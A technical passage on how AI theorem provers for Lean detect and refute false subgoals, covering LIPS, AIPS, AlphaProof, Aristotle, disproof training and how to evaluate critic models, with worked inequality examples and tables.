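Roots and fractions make this worse, because solvers often replace them with new variables. For example, √x + √y + z² = 0 has three variables, but writing it as polynomials requires two more, one for each root.

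### How LIPS filters out false inequalities

Olympiad inequalities are a natural place to use these solvers, because their proofs consist largely of steps that can go too far. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proving Olympiad Inequalities by Synergizing LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning*, built a Lean prover called LIPS that checks such steps for counterexamples. Their main example concerns positive real numbers a, b and c with a² + b² + c² = 1:

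1/(a² + 2) + 1/(b² + 2) + 1/(c² + 2) ≤ 1/(6ab + c²) + 1/(6bc + a²) + 1/(6ca + b²)

LIPS uses two kinds of tactic. Rewriting tactics, which a language model proposes, replace the goal with an equivalent one. Scaling tactics apply a known inequality to make the left side larger or the right side smaller. Scaling tactics are unsafe because applying an inequality that is too loose makes the goal false.

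One such known inequality is the two-variable AM-GM inequality, u² + v² ≥ 2uv. A symbolic matcher found 162 ways to apply it to the example. One is to set u = a and v = √2, which gives a² + 2 ≥ 2√2·a. Applying this to the corresponding term for each variable turns the left side into

1/(2√2·a) + 1/(2√2·b) + 1/(2√2·c)

At a = b = c = √3/3, the left side is about 1.84 and the right side is 9/7, or about 1.29, so the new goal is false. Only six of the 162 applications lead to true goals, so a prover that chose among them at random would reach a false goal 96% of the time.

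The six good applications set u and v to two of the variables. For example, 6ab ≤ 3a² + 3b², so replacing 6ab makes the first fraction on the right smaller. Since a² + b² + c² = 1, its new denominator 3a² + 3b² + c² equals 3 − 2c². After the same step on the other two fractions, the goal becomes

1/(a² + 2) + 1/(b² + 2) + 1/(c² + 2) ≤ 1/(3 − 2a²) + 1/(3 − 2b²) + 1/(3 − 2c²)

No term now mixes the variables, so LIPS can finish by comparing terms in pairs. For every x between 0 and 1,

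1/(3 − 2x) − 1/(x + 2) ≥ (27/49)(x − 1/3)

Setting x to a², b² and c² and adding the three results proves the theorem, because the squares add up to 1, which makes the right side of the sum zero.

LIPS checks each scaling tactic before it enters the search:

1. It evaluates the new goal at counterexamples stored from earlier checks.
2. If none of them refutes the goal, it runs four solvers, including Z3 and cvc5. The whole search has a limit of five seconds.
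3. If the solvers fail, a numerical optimiser looks for a point where the right side minus the left side is negative.
4. It discards the tactic if it finds a counterexample, and stores the point for later checks. Otherwise it keeps the tactic.

Stored counterexamples are especially effective here. At a = b = c = √3/3, both sides of the original inequality equal 9/7, so any step that makes the left side larger or the right side smaller at that point produces a false goal. AM-GM is an equality only when u = v, so a little arithmetic at this one point refutes every application in which u and v differ there. A system that reuses such points must recheck them against the hypotheses whenever a tactic changes the hypotheses.

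The solvers that LIPS uses can't prove the original inequality, but they can refute many false goals derived from it. Refuting a goal by cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD) can take less work than proving one, because the solver can stop at the first cell where the goal fails instead of covering every cell. Li and colleagues add that CAD solvers' heuristics are mostly designed to find counterexamples quickly.

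The same solvers also caught mistakes in proofs written by people. In one solution posted online, to a Japanese olympiad problem from 1997, the author replaced the left side with a lower bound and then had to show that

(a + b + c)² / (3(a² + b² + c²) + 2(ab + bc + ca)) ≥ 3/5

At a = b = 1 and c = 1/2, this fraction is 25/43, which is less than 3/5. The original inequality is true, so the author took an unsafe step.

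### Results of LIPS

Li and colleagues report that LIPS proved 56 of 61 competition problems within 90 minutes each, compared with 41 for the best earlier method, a group of CAD-based solvers. (The paper's separate LIPS results for the two problem sets add up to 55, not 56.) On a third set of 100 harder inequalities, LIPS proved 68 and the solvers proved 54.

None of the experiments removes only the counterexample filter, so we don't know how many of these proofs depended on it. With the filter still running, replacing the language model's ranking of goals with a random choice lowered the success rate on one set from 95.1% to 41.2%, so good ranking still mattered when false goals were being discarded.

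On 41 problems, the solvers took under five minutes to settle everything they could, and longer runs settled nothing more. A short time limit therefore loses little, as with testing.

LIPS did much worse when He and colleagues reran it for their *IneqAgent* experiments, despite a longer time limit of two hours. It solved 7 of 20 olympiad problems, whereas its creators had reported solving 16 of them. Overall, it solved 42% of 186 problems. Hardware may explain part of the drop, since LIPS originally had 192 processor cores for each problem and the new tests used a desktop computer.

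Provers can now do well on these problems without LIPS's filter. In the same experiments, a language-model agent that wrote Lean proofs and revised them after errors solved 168 of the 186 problems. Adding tree search and symbolic tools raised this to 175. Those tools try to prove inequalities and don't look for counterexamples. But *IneqAgent* avoids one source of false goals by building on a new lemma only after Lean has accepted a full proof of it.

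### Checking when the two sides are equal

*Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (Wei, Sun and Wang, 2024) describes AIPS, an earlier inequality prover that relies on a learned critic. The critic is a neural network that rates each goal's difficulty between 0 and 1, and the search works on the most promising goal first.

After each successful proof, training multiplies the difficulty rating of every goal on the proof path by 0.3 and raises the ratings of the other goals in the search. A goal rated 0.5 would move to 0.15 if it was on the path and to at least 0.65 if it wasn't. Like Wu and colleagues' sibling pairs, these labels don't distinguish false goals from true ones that the proof didn't need.

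The trained critic helped AIPS solve 10 of 20 olympiad problems, compared with 7 before this training and 4 when the same system searched without a critic. Twenty problems is a small sample, but Wei and colleagues also found that search took fewer steps as training went on.

AIPS also uses a symbolic check when it generates practice theorems, keeping only inequalities whose two sides are equal at some point, such as a = b = c. According to Li and colleagues, it applies the same condition to subgoals during a proof. This is sound if the original inequality L ≤ R is tight, meaning L = R at some point. If a tactic replaces L with something larger at that point, the new left side exceeds R there and the new goal is false.

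But the check works only if the original theorem is tight. The inequality x ≤ x² + 1 is never an equality for real x, so a prover that required equality would reject good steps towards proving it. Li and colleagues left the rule out of LIPS to keep the system general. Their own filter pruned more effectively on 13 of the 20 problems, and by an average of 7.92% across all 20.

Passing the check doesn't prove that a goal is true, either. Li and colleagues print the prompt in which a language model ranks the remaining candidates for their main example. One of the three candidates comes from merging the fractions on the right:

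1/(a² + 2) + 1/(b² + 2) + 1/(c² + 2) ≤ 9/(7a² + 7b² + 7c²)

Since a² + b² + c² = 1, the right side is always 9/7. At a = b = 2/3 and c = 1/3, the left side is 270/209, or about 1.292, which is larger than 9/7, or about 1.286, so the goal is false. It fails at every allowed point except a = b = c, where both sides are equal. The equality check and the stored counterexample from the AM-GM step both test that point, so neither would reject the goal.

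Li and colleagues list this goal as a candidate without noting that it is false. They prompt the model to favour changes that "reduce the proving difficulty", and a single fraction on the right looks simpler than three. LIPS found its proof through another candidate, but the example shows how a false goal can get past a filter built to remove such goals and reach a critic.

### False counterexamples from rounding

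LIPS's numerical fallback has the opposite weakness, in that it can refute a true goal. The two sides of the original inequality are equal at a = b = c = √3/3, so the smallest difference between them is zero. A computer that rounds √3/3 may calculate a tiny negative difference instead.

Equations among the hypotheses can also lead to false counterexamples. Suppose an optimiser stops at a = b = c = 0.578. The squares add up to about 1.002, which it might accept as close enough to the required 1. The left side of the original inequality is then about 1.2853 and the right side about 1.2828, so the point looks like a counterexample, even though the inequality is true whenever the squares add up to exactly 1.

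Real optimisers use many more digits, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Olympiad inequalities are often tight, so this problem can arise where an optimiser is most likely to finish. A designer should confirm a numerical counterexample exactly before calling the goal refuted.

Fractions are often the easiest way to check a counterexample exactly. The values 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 satisfy a² + b² + c² = 1, and Lean can compare 270/209 with 9/7 without rounding. If the counterexample has to involve a root, the checker can use the polynomial equation that defines the root. For example, at √3/3 the two sides of the false AM-GM goal are 3√6/4 and 9/7. Their squares are 27/8 and 81/49, so the first side is larger.

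Rounding causes the same problem for proofs. A common way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares, for example

2x² + 2xy − 3x + y² + 9/4 = (x + y)² + (x − 3/2)²

A numerical solver might return 1.4999997 instead of 3/2, and the two sides of the identity would no longer match. *IneqAgent* therefore converts the solver's output into exact fractions, corrects the coefficients and checks the whole identity again. In its proof of a strengthened case of Dittert's conjecture, a problem about matrices, the inequality held with equality at one matrix, so every square had to be exactly zero there. He et al. imposed that condition before rounding so that rounding couldn't break it. If the search for squares fails, the goal stays unresolved.

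### Goals outside these fragments

Small changes can take a goal out of a decidable fragment. The earlier goal y > 0 ⊢ 61 × y² + 1 ≠ x² is hard to refute over the natural numbers but easy over the real numbers, where y = 1 and x = √62 is a counterexample. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in the natural numbers, and the same is true for the integers.

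Adding an unknown function is also enough. Brown, Chvalovský and colleagues (2025), in *SMT and Functional Equation Solving over the Reals*, studied olympiad problems that ask for every function satisfying an equation such as

f(x² + y) + f(f(x) − y) = 2f(f(x)) + 2y²

The answer is f(x) = x², but cvc5 and another leading prover, Vampire, couldn't show within ten minutes that no other function works. When Brown and colleagues added six hand-picked substitutions for x and y, both finished within a second. The solvers could handle the arithmetic but couldn't find the right substitutions themselves.

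Even collections of only inequalities contain goals that aren't polynomial. He et al. assembled 74 inequalities from research papers and verification projects, and 25 of them contain non-polynomial terms, such as fractions with variable denominators, square roots, logarithms or sines. Solvers can turn fractions and square roots into polynomials by adding variables, but this doesn't generally work for logarithms and sines.

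Inequalities are a small part of mathematics, and *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that general theorem-proving collections such as miniF2F and ProofNet contain few of them. Most goals about groups, infinite sets or arbitrary functions cannot be decided by any procedure in the table, and neither can many goals about lists, which need induction. For these goals, a designer can run the prover on the negation.

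## Proving the negation of a goal

A prover can try to refute a goal by stating its negation as a new theorem and proving it. This works for any goal Lean can express, including goals about groups, infinite sets and arbitrary functions. Lean checks the proof of the negation, so a successful attempt refutes the goal, but a failed attempt leaves it unresolved.

Axiom Math, a company that builds AI provers, has a disproving tool that distinguishes between disproving a goal and failing to disprove it. Given the claim 2 = 3, the tool reports that the goal is false and includes a proof of the negation. Given 1 = 1, it reports only that it failed to prove the negation.

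### Negating the whole goal

The negation has to cover the variables and hypotheses as well as the conclusion. For the theorem n ≤ m ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k, there are three steps:

1. Move the variables and hypotheses into the conclusion: ∀ n m k, n ≤ m → n + k ≤ m + k
2. Negate the whole statement: ¬(∀ n m k, n ≤ m → n + k ≤ m + k)
3. Push the negation inwards: ∃ n m k, n ≤ m ∧ m + k < n + k

The last statement has no proof, because the theorem is true. After `clear h₀`, the same steps give ∃ n m k, m + k < n + k, which is proved by taking n = 1, m = 0 and k = 0.

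To prove the negation of a goal that says C holds for every x satisfying the hypotheses H, the prover must show that C fails for at least one such x. Keeping the hypotheses and replacing C with ¬C is a tempting shortcut, but it requires C to fail for every such x. The shortcut can miss a false goal, and when no x satisfies H, it can also appear to refute a true one. In this table, x is a real number and n is a natural number.

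| Goal | Is it true? | Shortcut: prove ¬C from H | Correct negation: prove ∃x (H ∧ ¬C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⊢ x ≤ x² | No | Fails, since C holds at x = 2 | Succeeds with x = 1/2 |
| x > 1 ⊢ False | No | Succeeds | Succeeds with x = 2 |
| n < 3, n > 5 ⊢ n = 4 | Yes | Succeeds | Fails, since no n satisfies H |

The hypotheses in the last row contradict each other, so they imply everything. Lean's `omega` can prove both n = 4 and n ≠ 4 from them. A system that used the shortcut would mark the goal as refuted, even though one tactic can finish it. Impossible branches of case splits produce goals like this.

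In the second row, the shortcut gives the right answer only because ¬False is provable whatever the hypotheses are. It therefore "refutes" every goal whose conclusion is False, including every goal that `by_contra` produces, even though `by_contra` is safe. A reward that relied on this check to catch bad uses of `exfalso` would also penalise every proof by contradiction.

If one also proves that some x satisfies the hypotheses, the two proofs together refute the goal. This repaired shortcut still misses goals that fail for only some values, as the first row shows.

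Leaving a variable out of the negation can make it unprovable. For example, suppose the false goal is that a * b = b * a for all elements a and b of every group G. If the checker keeps G fixed, the prover has to find two elements that don't commute in an unspecified group, which is impossible because G might be commutative. The full negation lets the prover choose a noncommutative G, such as the group of permutations of three objects.

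### Disproving whole statements

AlphaProof carries out the three steps with a custom tactic, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain. The tactic moves all the hypotheses into the goal, swaps the result for its negation and tidies up the quantifiers. The swap uses a private axiom, which has this form for any statement α:

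(α → False) → α

AlphaProof adds an axiom that turns a disproof of α into a proof of α. The axiom is mathematically absurd, but AlphaProof needs it only so that Lean will let a search that began at α continue from its negation. Hubert and colleagues then separately check that every finished proof or disproof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Anyone who uses this method has to keep that check and record a proof of the negation as a disproof of α.

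AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements that a language model had translated into Lean. For each attempt, a scheduler picks a statement and randomly selects whether AlphaProof will try to prove or disprove it. The supplementary tables of Hubert and colleagues list a disproof rate of 50% and a search budget that starts at 250 simulations and grows by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000. Once AlphaProof has disproved a statement, the scheduler never picks it again.

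The scheduler chooses whether to prove or disprove a whole statement before the search begins, and the paper describes no disproof attempts on goals that come up during a proof. If AlphaProof reached a false goal through `exfalso`, it would presumably use search budget trying to prove it.

Very hard problems are a partial exception. For these, AlphaProof trains on hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, some of which are possible lemmas or simulated proof steps. It tries to prove or disprove each variant as a separate statement, so it can refute a false lemma.

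Wu and colleagues also tried to prove or disprove whole statements, using a large collection of machine-translated problems:

| Outcome | Statements |
|---|---|
| Proved | 10,880 |
| Disproved | 3,195 |
| Unresolved | 68,200 |

About 23% of the settled statements were false. The share may differ among the unresolved ones, which could be mostly true but hard to prove, or mostly false with disproofs that the prover couldn't find. It is also not an estimate of how often tactics produce false goals, because a false statement in this collection may be a bad translation of a sensible problem, whereas a false subgoal comes from a bad step in a proof.

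Stronger provers leave far fewer goals unresolved on some collections. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that, of 189 claims that a program meets its specification, Aristotle proved 160, disproved 23 and left six unresolved.

One of the disproofs concerns a program that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. The counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. The numbers 4 and 1 both appear twice, and the specification requires tied numbers to be returned in order of first appearance, which the program does not ensure. The printed proof begins as an attempt to prove the claim. After a comment that the opposite is provable, the command `negate_state` switches to the negation, and two more commands complete the proof.

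The last of these commands, `native_decide`, runs the calculation as compiled code. It relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel and adds an axiom recording this, which AlphaProof's final check would reject. For small calculations, a designer can often use `decide` instead to get a disproof that depends only on the kernel.

### Aristotle's negation move

Aristotle can also disprove goals that come up in the middle of a proof. According to *Aristotle*, the system's search adds one move to every state with a single goal, and this move leads to the goal's negation. The search can then divide its budget between the negation and the ordinary tactics.

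Suppose the theorem is x ≤ x² + 1 for real x, and the prover tries `suffices h : x ≤ x^2 by linarith`. This leaves the false goal x ≤ x². The search can keep trying tactics on that goal, or it can take the negation move and get

⊢ ∃ x : ℝ, x² < x

The tactics `use 1/2` and `norm_num` prove the negation. This refutes the goal x ≤ x², so the search can stop working on it. The `suffices` step therefore can't lead to a proof, and if it had left other subgoals, the search could drop those too. The original theorem stays open, and `nlinarith` can still prove it. If the refuted goal had been the original theorem, the search would have ended with a disproof.

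When the search updates its scores, it has to treat the negation move differently from a tactic, because a successful negation move shows that the goal is false instead of proving it. A high critic score for the negation is therefore evidence against the goal, and averaging it with the other scores would make a false goal look more promising.

Aristotle treats two states as the same if they have the same variables, hypotheses and conclusion, so a single disproof can close a goal that the search reached by several routes.

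When a step leaves several goals and any of them contains a metavariable, Aristotle keeps them together in one state and offers no negation move for that state. This prevents it from mistakenly refuting ?m ≤ 5 on its own, but it also prevents it from trying to disprove an unprovable pair such as 5 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 2 until a tactic assigns ?m a value.

A bigger limitation for false goals with high scores is that the search can't disprove a goal until it visits it, and Aristotle tends to leave easy-looking subgoals until last. Even when the search reaches such a goal, the critic's score may influence how much budget goes to the negation. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for negations would make disproofs less dependent on the critic, but it would waste some effort on true goals.

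### Training a model to disprove

Proving a negation usually means proving that something exists, and provers have seen few proofs of that kind in training. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li and colleagues create more of them by damaging theorems that already have proofs. They take a theorem with hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and conclusion C, and drop H₁. This is what `clear` does to a goal. If the theorem needed H₁, the shortened version is false, and the model's task is to prove

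∃x (H₂(x) ∧ ¬C(x))

One example comes from a competition problem about a sequence of integers. For every n ≥ 5,

x(n) + x(n − 2) + x(n − 4) = x(n − 1) + x(n − 3)

The hypotheses also give x(10) = −267, x(11) = 211, x(12) = 375 and x(13) ≠ 420. The conclusion is x(14) ≠ 523. The rule gives x(14) = x(13) + 103. The theorem is therefore false without the hypothesis x(13) ≠ 420, and any counterexample must have x(13) = 420 and x(14) = 523.

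An earlier draft of the paper got the negation wrong in this example. Its target was a sequence with x(14) ≠ 523, which is the original conclusion, and a model answered with a sequence where x(14) = 0, which satisfies the theorem's conclusion and so doesn't refute the theorem. The current version corrects the example, but its general description still gives the target as ∃x (H₂(x) → C(x)), which any x that violates H₂ satisfies. The correction doesn't show whether the same mistake affected other problems. If it did, some of the results below would overstate how well the model refutes false statements.

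Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 problems from 322,000 theorems. About 77% of the problems came from lemmas and intermediate steps in proofs that language models had written for competition problems, so much of the training material resembles the goals that arise during a proof search. But it covers only goals made false by dropping a hypothesis, and a prover can reach a false goal in other ways, such as choosing the wrong side of P ∨ Q.

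Some of the 575,000 statements may be true. Before dropping hypotheses to create new problems, Li and colleagues remove those that the known proof doesn't use, and they describe this as a guarantee that the new problems are valid. But a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. For example, a proof could multiply inequalities to get x² ≥ 0 from x > 1, but x² ≥ 0 is still true without x > 1.

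Two small models share the work. Qwen3 8B suggests a counterexample in ordinary language, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B tries to write a Lean proof that uses it. Each suggestion earns a reward of

0.8 × (1 if Lean accepts the proof of the target) + 0.2 × (1 if Lean accepts a proof that H₁ fails)

The second part works because a counterexample to the shortened theorem must violate the dropped hypothesis, H₁. If it satisfied H₁, it would also be a counterexample to the original theorem, which has a proof. Showing that H₁ fails is usually easier, so the models get some feedback even on problems they can't solve. On 3,000 held-out problems, models trained with both rewards succeeded on about 54% in nine tries, compared with 47% for the main reward alone.

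A suggestion can earn the 0.2 without refuting anything. In the example above, any sequence with x(13) = 420 earns it, even if the sequence breaks the rule everywhere. This is fine for training a disprover, but only the main target counts as a check that a goal is false.

Writing the proof limited performance more than finding the counterexample did. Before training, the two models, one suggesting counterexamples and the other writing proofs, solved 26.2% of the held-out problems on the first try. Training only the counterexample model raised this to 30.9%, training only the proof model raised it to 47.2%, and training both raised it to 49.8%. Li and colleagues note that the proof model often didn't use the counterexample it was given, and that the counterexample model made mistakes in simple calculations.

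### What the test results measure

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on three new sets of statements. The table shows how many the models refuted. Nine tries means three suggested counterexamples with three proof attempts each.

| Test set | Contents | One try | Four tries | Nine tries | Best other model, nine tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOR-COUNTER | 1,058 textbook counterexample problems | 222 | 274 | 302 | 224 |
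| VERI-REASON | About 3,000 steps from attempted proofs | 213 | 260 | 295 | 234 |
| VERI-FORMALIZE | About 3,000 machine translations of problems | 174 | 255 | 313 | 249 |

VERI-REASON is the most relevant set because its statements are steps that the prover DSP+ proposed while working on real problems. The trained pair refuted 213 of them on the first try, compared with 144 for the best of the other models. General-purpose models did worse, with 54 for GPT-4.1-mini and 5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but these were inexpensive models from 2025, so their results are weak evidence about current ones.

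It would be a mistake to read 295 out of 3,000 as a detection rate of 10%. A detection rate is the number of refuted goals divided by the number of false goals, and nobody knows how many of the 3,000 steps are false. The same 295 refutations could mean very different things:

| False steps in the set | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 15% |

Li and colleagues report counts instead of percentages because the sets contain inaccuracies. The counts are still useful for comparing models on the same statements. They also give a minimum number of false steps, since a true step can't be correctly refuted. If the targets were stated correctly, at least one in ten of these steps was false. How far this rate applies to other provers depends on how the set's makers chose the steps.

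FOR-COUNTER comes closer to measuring a real detection rate, because its claims come from textbook counterexample problems and should all be false. The trained models refuted 28.5% of them in nine tries. But a language model translated the problems into Lean, and a bad translation can make a false claim true.

Measuring detection properly requires statements known to be false. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs*, created some by planting one bug in each of 11 versions of working programs. Their system translates a program into Lean, tries to prove that it meets its specification and then tries to prove the negation of whatever it couldn't prove. The paper reports that counterexamples found eight of the bugs, but its detailed results attribute only five to this stage. Three other bugs had already led to badly stated theorems,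 which made the later test meaningless. The system therefore produced disproofs for five of the eight bugs on which this stage could be fairly tested, which is a small sample.

Some problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Hubert and colleagues had a language model generate 500 candidate answers for each. A statement with a wrong answer is false. Given ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6.

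### Why some disproofs are hard

The paper doesn't explain the gap, but the problems themselves suggest a reason. Problem 1 asks for every real number α such that the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The answer is the even integers. If a candidate answer is "all integers", then α = 1 and n = 2 refute it, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd.

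Problem 6 concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy a certain condition. It asks for the smallest c such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than c different values, and the answer is 2. Refuting the answer 3 requires proving that two values are always enough, and refuting the answer 1 requires constructing a function with two values and checking the condition for every pair of rational numbers. Each of these is half of the original problem. AlphaProof needed two to three days of extra training to solve this problem, so it isn't surprising that ten minutes were rarely enough to disprove a wrong answer.

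The form of the goal matters here. If a false goal asserts that something holds for every number, one counterexample refutes it. If it asserts that something exists, a disproof has to rule out every possibility. Suppose an unsafe step leaves the goal of finding positive integers x, y and z and an exponent n > 2 with

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

This goal is false, but its negation is Fermat's Last Theorem.

Even a single counterexample can take work to check. In the sequence example above, the rule has to hold for infinitely many n, so a prover that finds only the first few terms still lacks a disproof. Li and colleagues give a sequence that repeats every ten terms, which reduces the check to ten cases.

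Hard disproofs are a particular concern when a prover's reward is based on refutations. The prover would lose reward for false goals that are easy to refute, but false goals with hard disproofs would look the same as hard true ones.

### Dividing the budget

If a search alternates between a goal and its negation, it takes at most about twice as long as a search that works only on the provable one. AlphaProof instead chooses between them at random, which takes about the same time on average. The extra time is reasonable when there is no way to tell in advance which one has a proof.

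Xu and colleagues' system tries to prove a theorem first. It makes up to five attempts, with eight rounds of corrections each, and tries the negation only if they all fail. This saves money if most of the theorems are true. It could be expensive during a proof search, because the system would use up the whole proof budget on a false goal before trying a one-line disproof. In He and colleagues' overflow example, testing tools refuted more than half of the new states, so most proof attempts on those states would have been wasted.

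Xu and colleagues report an average cost of $2.19 to verify one of a program's functions. That experiment used programs without planted bugs and did not include attempts to prove negations, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of disproofs.

The VERI-REASON results show more clearly how quickly extra attempts become less useful. The first attempt at each step refuted about one step in 14. The next eight attempts per step refuted another 82 steps, or one for roughly every 270 attempts. Each attempt requires a model to write a proof and Lean to check it, with a limit of 60 seconds for the check alone.

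Wu and colleagues spent an average of 34 minutes of processor time on each statement they proved or disproved, and more than seven hours on each one they didn't. If Quickcheck and Nitpick find a counterexample, they usually do so within a few seconds, so it makes sense to run tools like these first and use the prover only on the goals they can't refute.

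## Testing and training critics to recognise false goals

Testing, decision procedures and proofs of the negation can also supply labelled goals for testing and training a critic.

Solve rates are a poor test of a critic. Wu and colleagues write that they lacked "a stable metric to measure critic models", which made it difficult to improve theirs from one version to the next. With four search passes per problem, giving half the passes to the critic raised the share of miniF2F test problems solved from 52.6% to 58.5%, but raised the share of validation problems solved only from 61.3% to 61.4%. The critic's measured benefit varied widely between the two sets, and neither result shows how it scored false goals.

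### Comparing a proved goal with a refuted sibling

A more direct test compares goals that come from the same parent:

1. Take goals that already have proofs, such as library theorems and the intermediate goals in their proofs. These are the parents.
2. Apply several tactics to each parent. Some should be the prover's own suggestions, and others should be deliberately unsafe, such as `clear`, `exfalso` and `left`.
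3. Treat everything one tactic leaves as a single child. Label the child proved if Lean accepts proofs of all its goals, refuted if a falsity check refutes any of them, and unresolved otherwise. (Goals that share a metavariable need a joint check.)
4. Pair each proved child with each refuted child of the same parent, and have the critic score both.

Sibling goals share most of their symbols and hypotheses, so a critic can't pass a test that compares them by learning that number theory is harder than algebra. Because the parent is provable, refuting a child shows that the tactic turned a provable goal into a false one.

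Three figures are worth reporting:

- the pair error rate, which is the share of pairs where the critic scores the refuted child higher (a tie counts as half an error)
- the false reward rate, which is the share of refuted children whose score would earn a reward
- the missed reward rate, which is the share of proved children whose score would not

A critic can order every pair correctly and still have a high false reward rate, because the reward depends on how a goal's score compares with a threshold or its parent's score, not with its sibling's. The missed reward rate is meant to detect a critic that scores everything close to zero.

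All three figures need a breakdown by tactic. Reinforcement learning pushes a prover towards whatever earns reward, so if the critic misjudges just one unsafe tactic out of ten, the prover may end up using that tactic all the time.

### A small example

Take the parent goal x > 1 ⊢ x² > 1, where x is a real number and the hypothesis is called h₀. Suppose a critic scores it 0.70. The labels in this table are real, but all the scores are invented.

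| Tactic | Child | Label | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `by_contra h` | x > 1, ¬(x² > 1) ⊢ False | Proved | 0.80 |
| `suffices h : x < x^2 by linarith` | x > 1 ⊢ x < x² | Proved | 0.75 |
| `exfalso` | x > 1 ⊢ False | Refuted by x = 2 | 0.85 |
| `clear h₀` | ⊢ x² > 1 | Refuted by x = 0 | 0.40 |

Two proved and two refuted children make four pairs of one proved and one refuted child. The critic scores the `exfalso` child above both proved children and the `clear` child below both, so it misorders two of the four pairs, an error rate of 50%.

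Suppose training rewards any tactic that raises the score above the parent's 0.70. It would reward `exfalso` but not `clear`, so the false reward rate would be 50% overall, 100% for `exfalso` and 0% for `clear`. The missed reward rate would be zero. Since `exfalso` also earns the largest reward of the four, the prover would learn to try it first.

A real test needs hundreds of parents. Pairs from one parent tend to succeed or fail together, so it is better to average within each parent before averaging across them. It would also help to report separately the pairs in which the refuted child is shorter. If most errors occur in these pairs, the critic has probably learned to prefer short goals.

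### Unresolved children

Nobody knows the right answer for the unresolved children, but dropping them makes the critic look better than it is, because the false goals that the falsity check misses are likely to be the ones that fool the critic.

Here is an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose that 100 of the children are false:

| False children | Number | Scored above the reward threshold |
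|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 60 | 6 |
| Unresolved | 40 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 26 |

Among the refuted children, the false reward rate is 10%. Among all the false children, it is 26%.

The designer can't calculate the 26%, because the unresolved group also contains true goals. Suppose it contains 20 true goals and the critic scores 10 of them above the threshold. The designer then sees 60 unresolved children, 30 of them above the threshold. If those 30 are all true and the other 30 are all false, the false reward rate is 6 out of 90, or about 7%. If those 30 are all false and the other 30 are all true, the rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%. An accurate report would give the range from 7% to 40%.

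Evaluators can narrow the range by drawing a random sample of the unresolved children and putting far more effort into each, with a longer search, a stronger prover or a mathematician. This would also correct the missed reward rate, which looks too low as well because the proved children are mostly easy ones and the hard true goals are left out.

### The nearest published figures

Nobody appears to have published results from a test like this. A rough version should be possible with existing data, because Wu and colleagues released the statements they proved and disproved, along with the proof states. But the statements are separate problems rather than sibling goals, and a critic could learn to spot badly translated problems without learning anything about unsafe tactics.

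One published figure sounds much closer than it is. Sadi (2026), in *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks*, a master's thesis at Vilnius University, reports that 75–83% of syntactically valid tactics are "logically incorrect". Sadi ran three provers on 1,000 theorems from Mathlib and calculated

error rate = 1 − (tactics that advance the proof) / (tactics that Lean can parse)

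Lean could parse 56,254 of the 65,999 tactics from Wu and colleagues' prover. Of the tactics it could parse, 9,661 advanced the proof, and the other 82.8% failed when Lean tried to apply them. Sadi's example is `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, used on a goal of the wrong type.

This measure normally counts an unsafe tactic as correct. Lean accepts `exfalso` and returns a new goal, so `exfalso` belongs with the 17% that advanced the proof. Sadi didn't measure how many of that 17% left a false goal.

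The thesis also adds a small critic to the same prover, and the solve rate rises from 45.7% to 51.9%. The critic's only inputs are seven yes/no features. Six record whether the goal contains "and", "or", "if and only if", "there exists", an equation or an order relation, and the seventh records whether more than one goal remains. With these features, the critic can give at most 128 different scores.

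This critic gives n ≤ m ⊢ n + k ≤ m + k the same score before and after `clear h₀`, even though the tactic makes the goal false. Both states have one goal, which contains an order relation and none of the other features.

It isn't clear that the critic produced the gain, either. Sadi changed several other things at the same time:

| Setting | Before | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (higher gives more varied tactics) | 0.7 | 0.85 |
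| Suggested tactics per state | 12 | 20 |
| Time limit per theorem | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Maximum states explored | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Extra training of the prover | No | Yes |

The critic removed only 640 branches across 1,000 theorems, although it also affected the order in which the search tried the rest. Another version of the prover, which tried to repair failed tactics, solved 45.9% with the same larger limits but the old temperature. So the larger limits probably don't explain the gain by themselves, but the higher temperature might. The number of searches that ran out of states to explore fell from 324 to 184, which Sadi attributes to the greater variety of tactics.

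### Which negative examples to train on

A critic needs examples of bad goals as well as good ones. *Aristotle* takes its good examples from successful proofs and its bad examples from nearby states that the prover either disproved or failed to prove after significant effort. Nearby states are useful for training, and sibling goals for testing, because both require the critic to distinguish between similar goals.

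The critic learns from disproved goals which small changes make a goal false, and from unproved goals what the current prover can't finish. Both are equally useful for guiding a search, since the search should avoid goals the prover can't finish whether or not they are true. But training on unproved goals can do harm when the critic's score is used as a reward, because a correct step towards a hard theorem often leaves a hard goal, and the prover would lose reward for taking that step.

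A single score doesn't distinguish false goals from true goals that are too hard for the prover. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a critic is trained on two families of 100 goals each, and the prover can prove 30 in each family. The remaining 70 are false and disproved by the prover in the first family, but true and too hard for it in the second. If the critic learns its labels well, it will score goals from both families at about 0.3.

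A critic could separate the two families if it had one output for the chance of a proof and another for the chance of a refutation. The first family should get about 0.3 for proof and 0.7 for refutation, and the second about 0.3 and 0. A reward designer could then penalise only the estimated chance of refutation. This seems well worth trying, though false goals that are hard to refute would still look like the second family.

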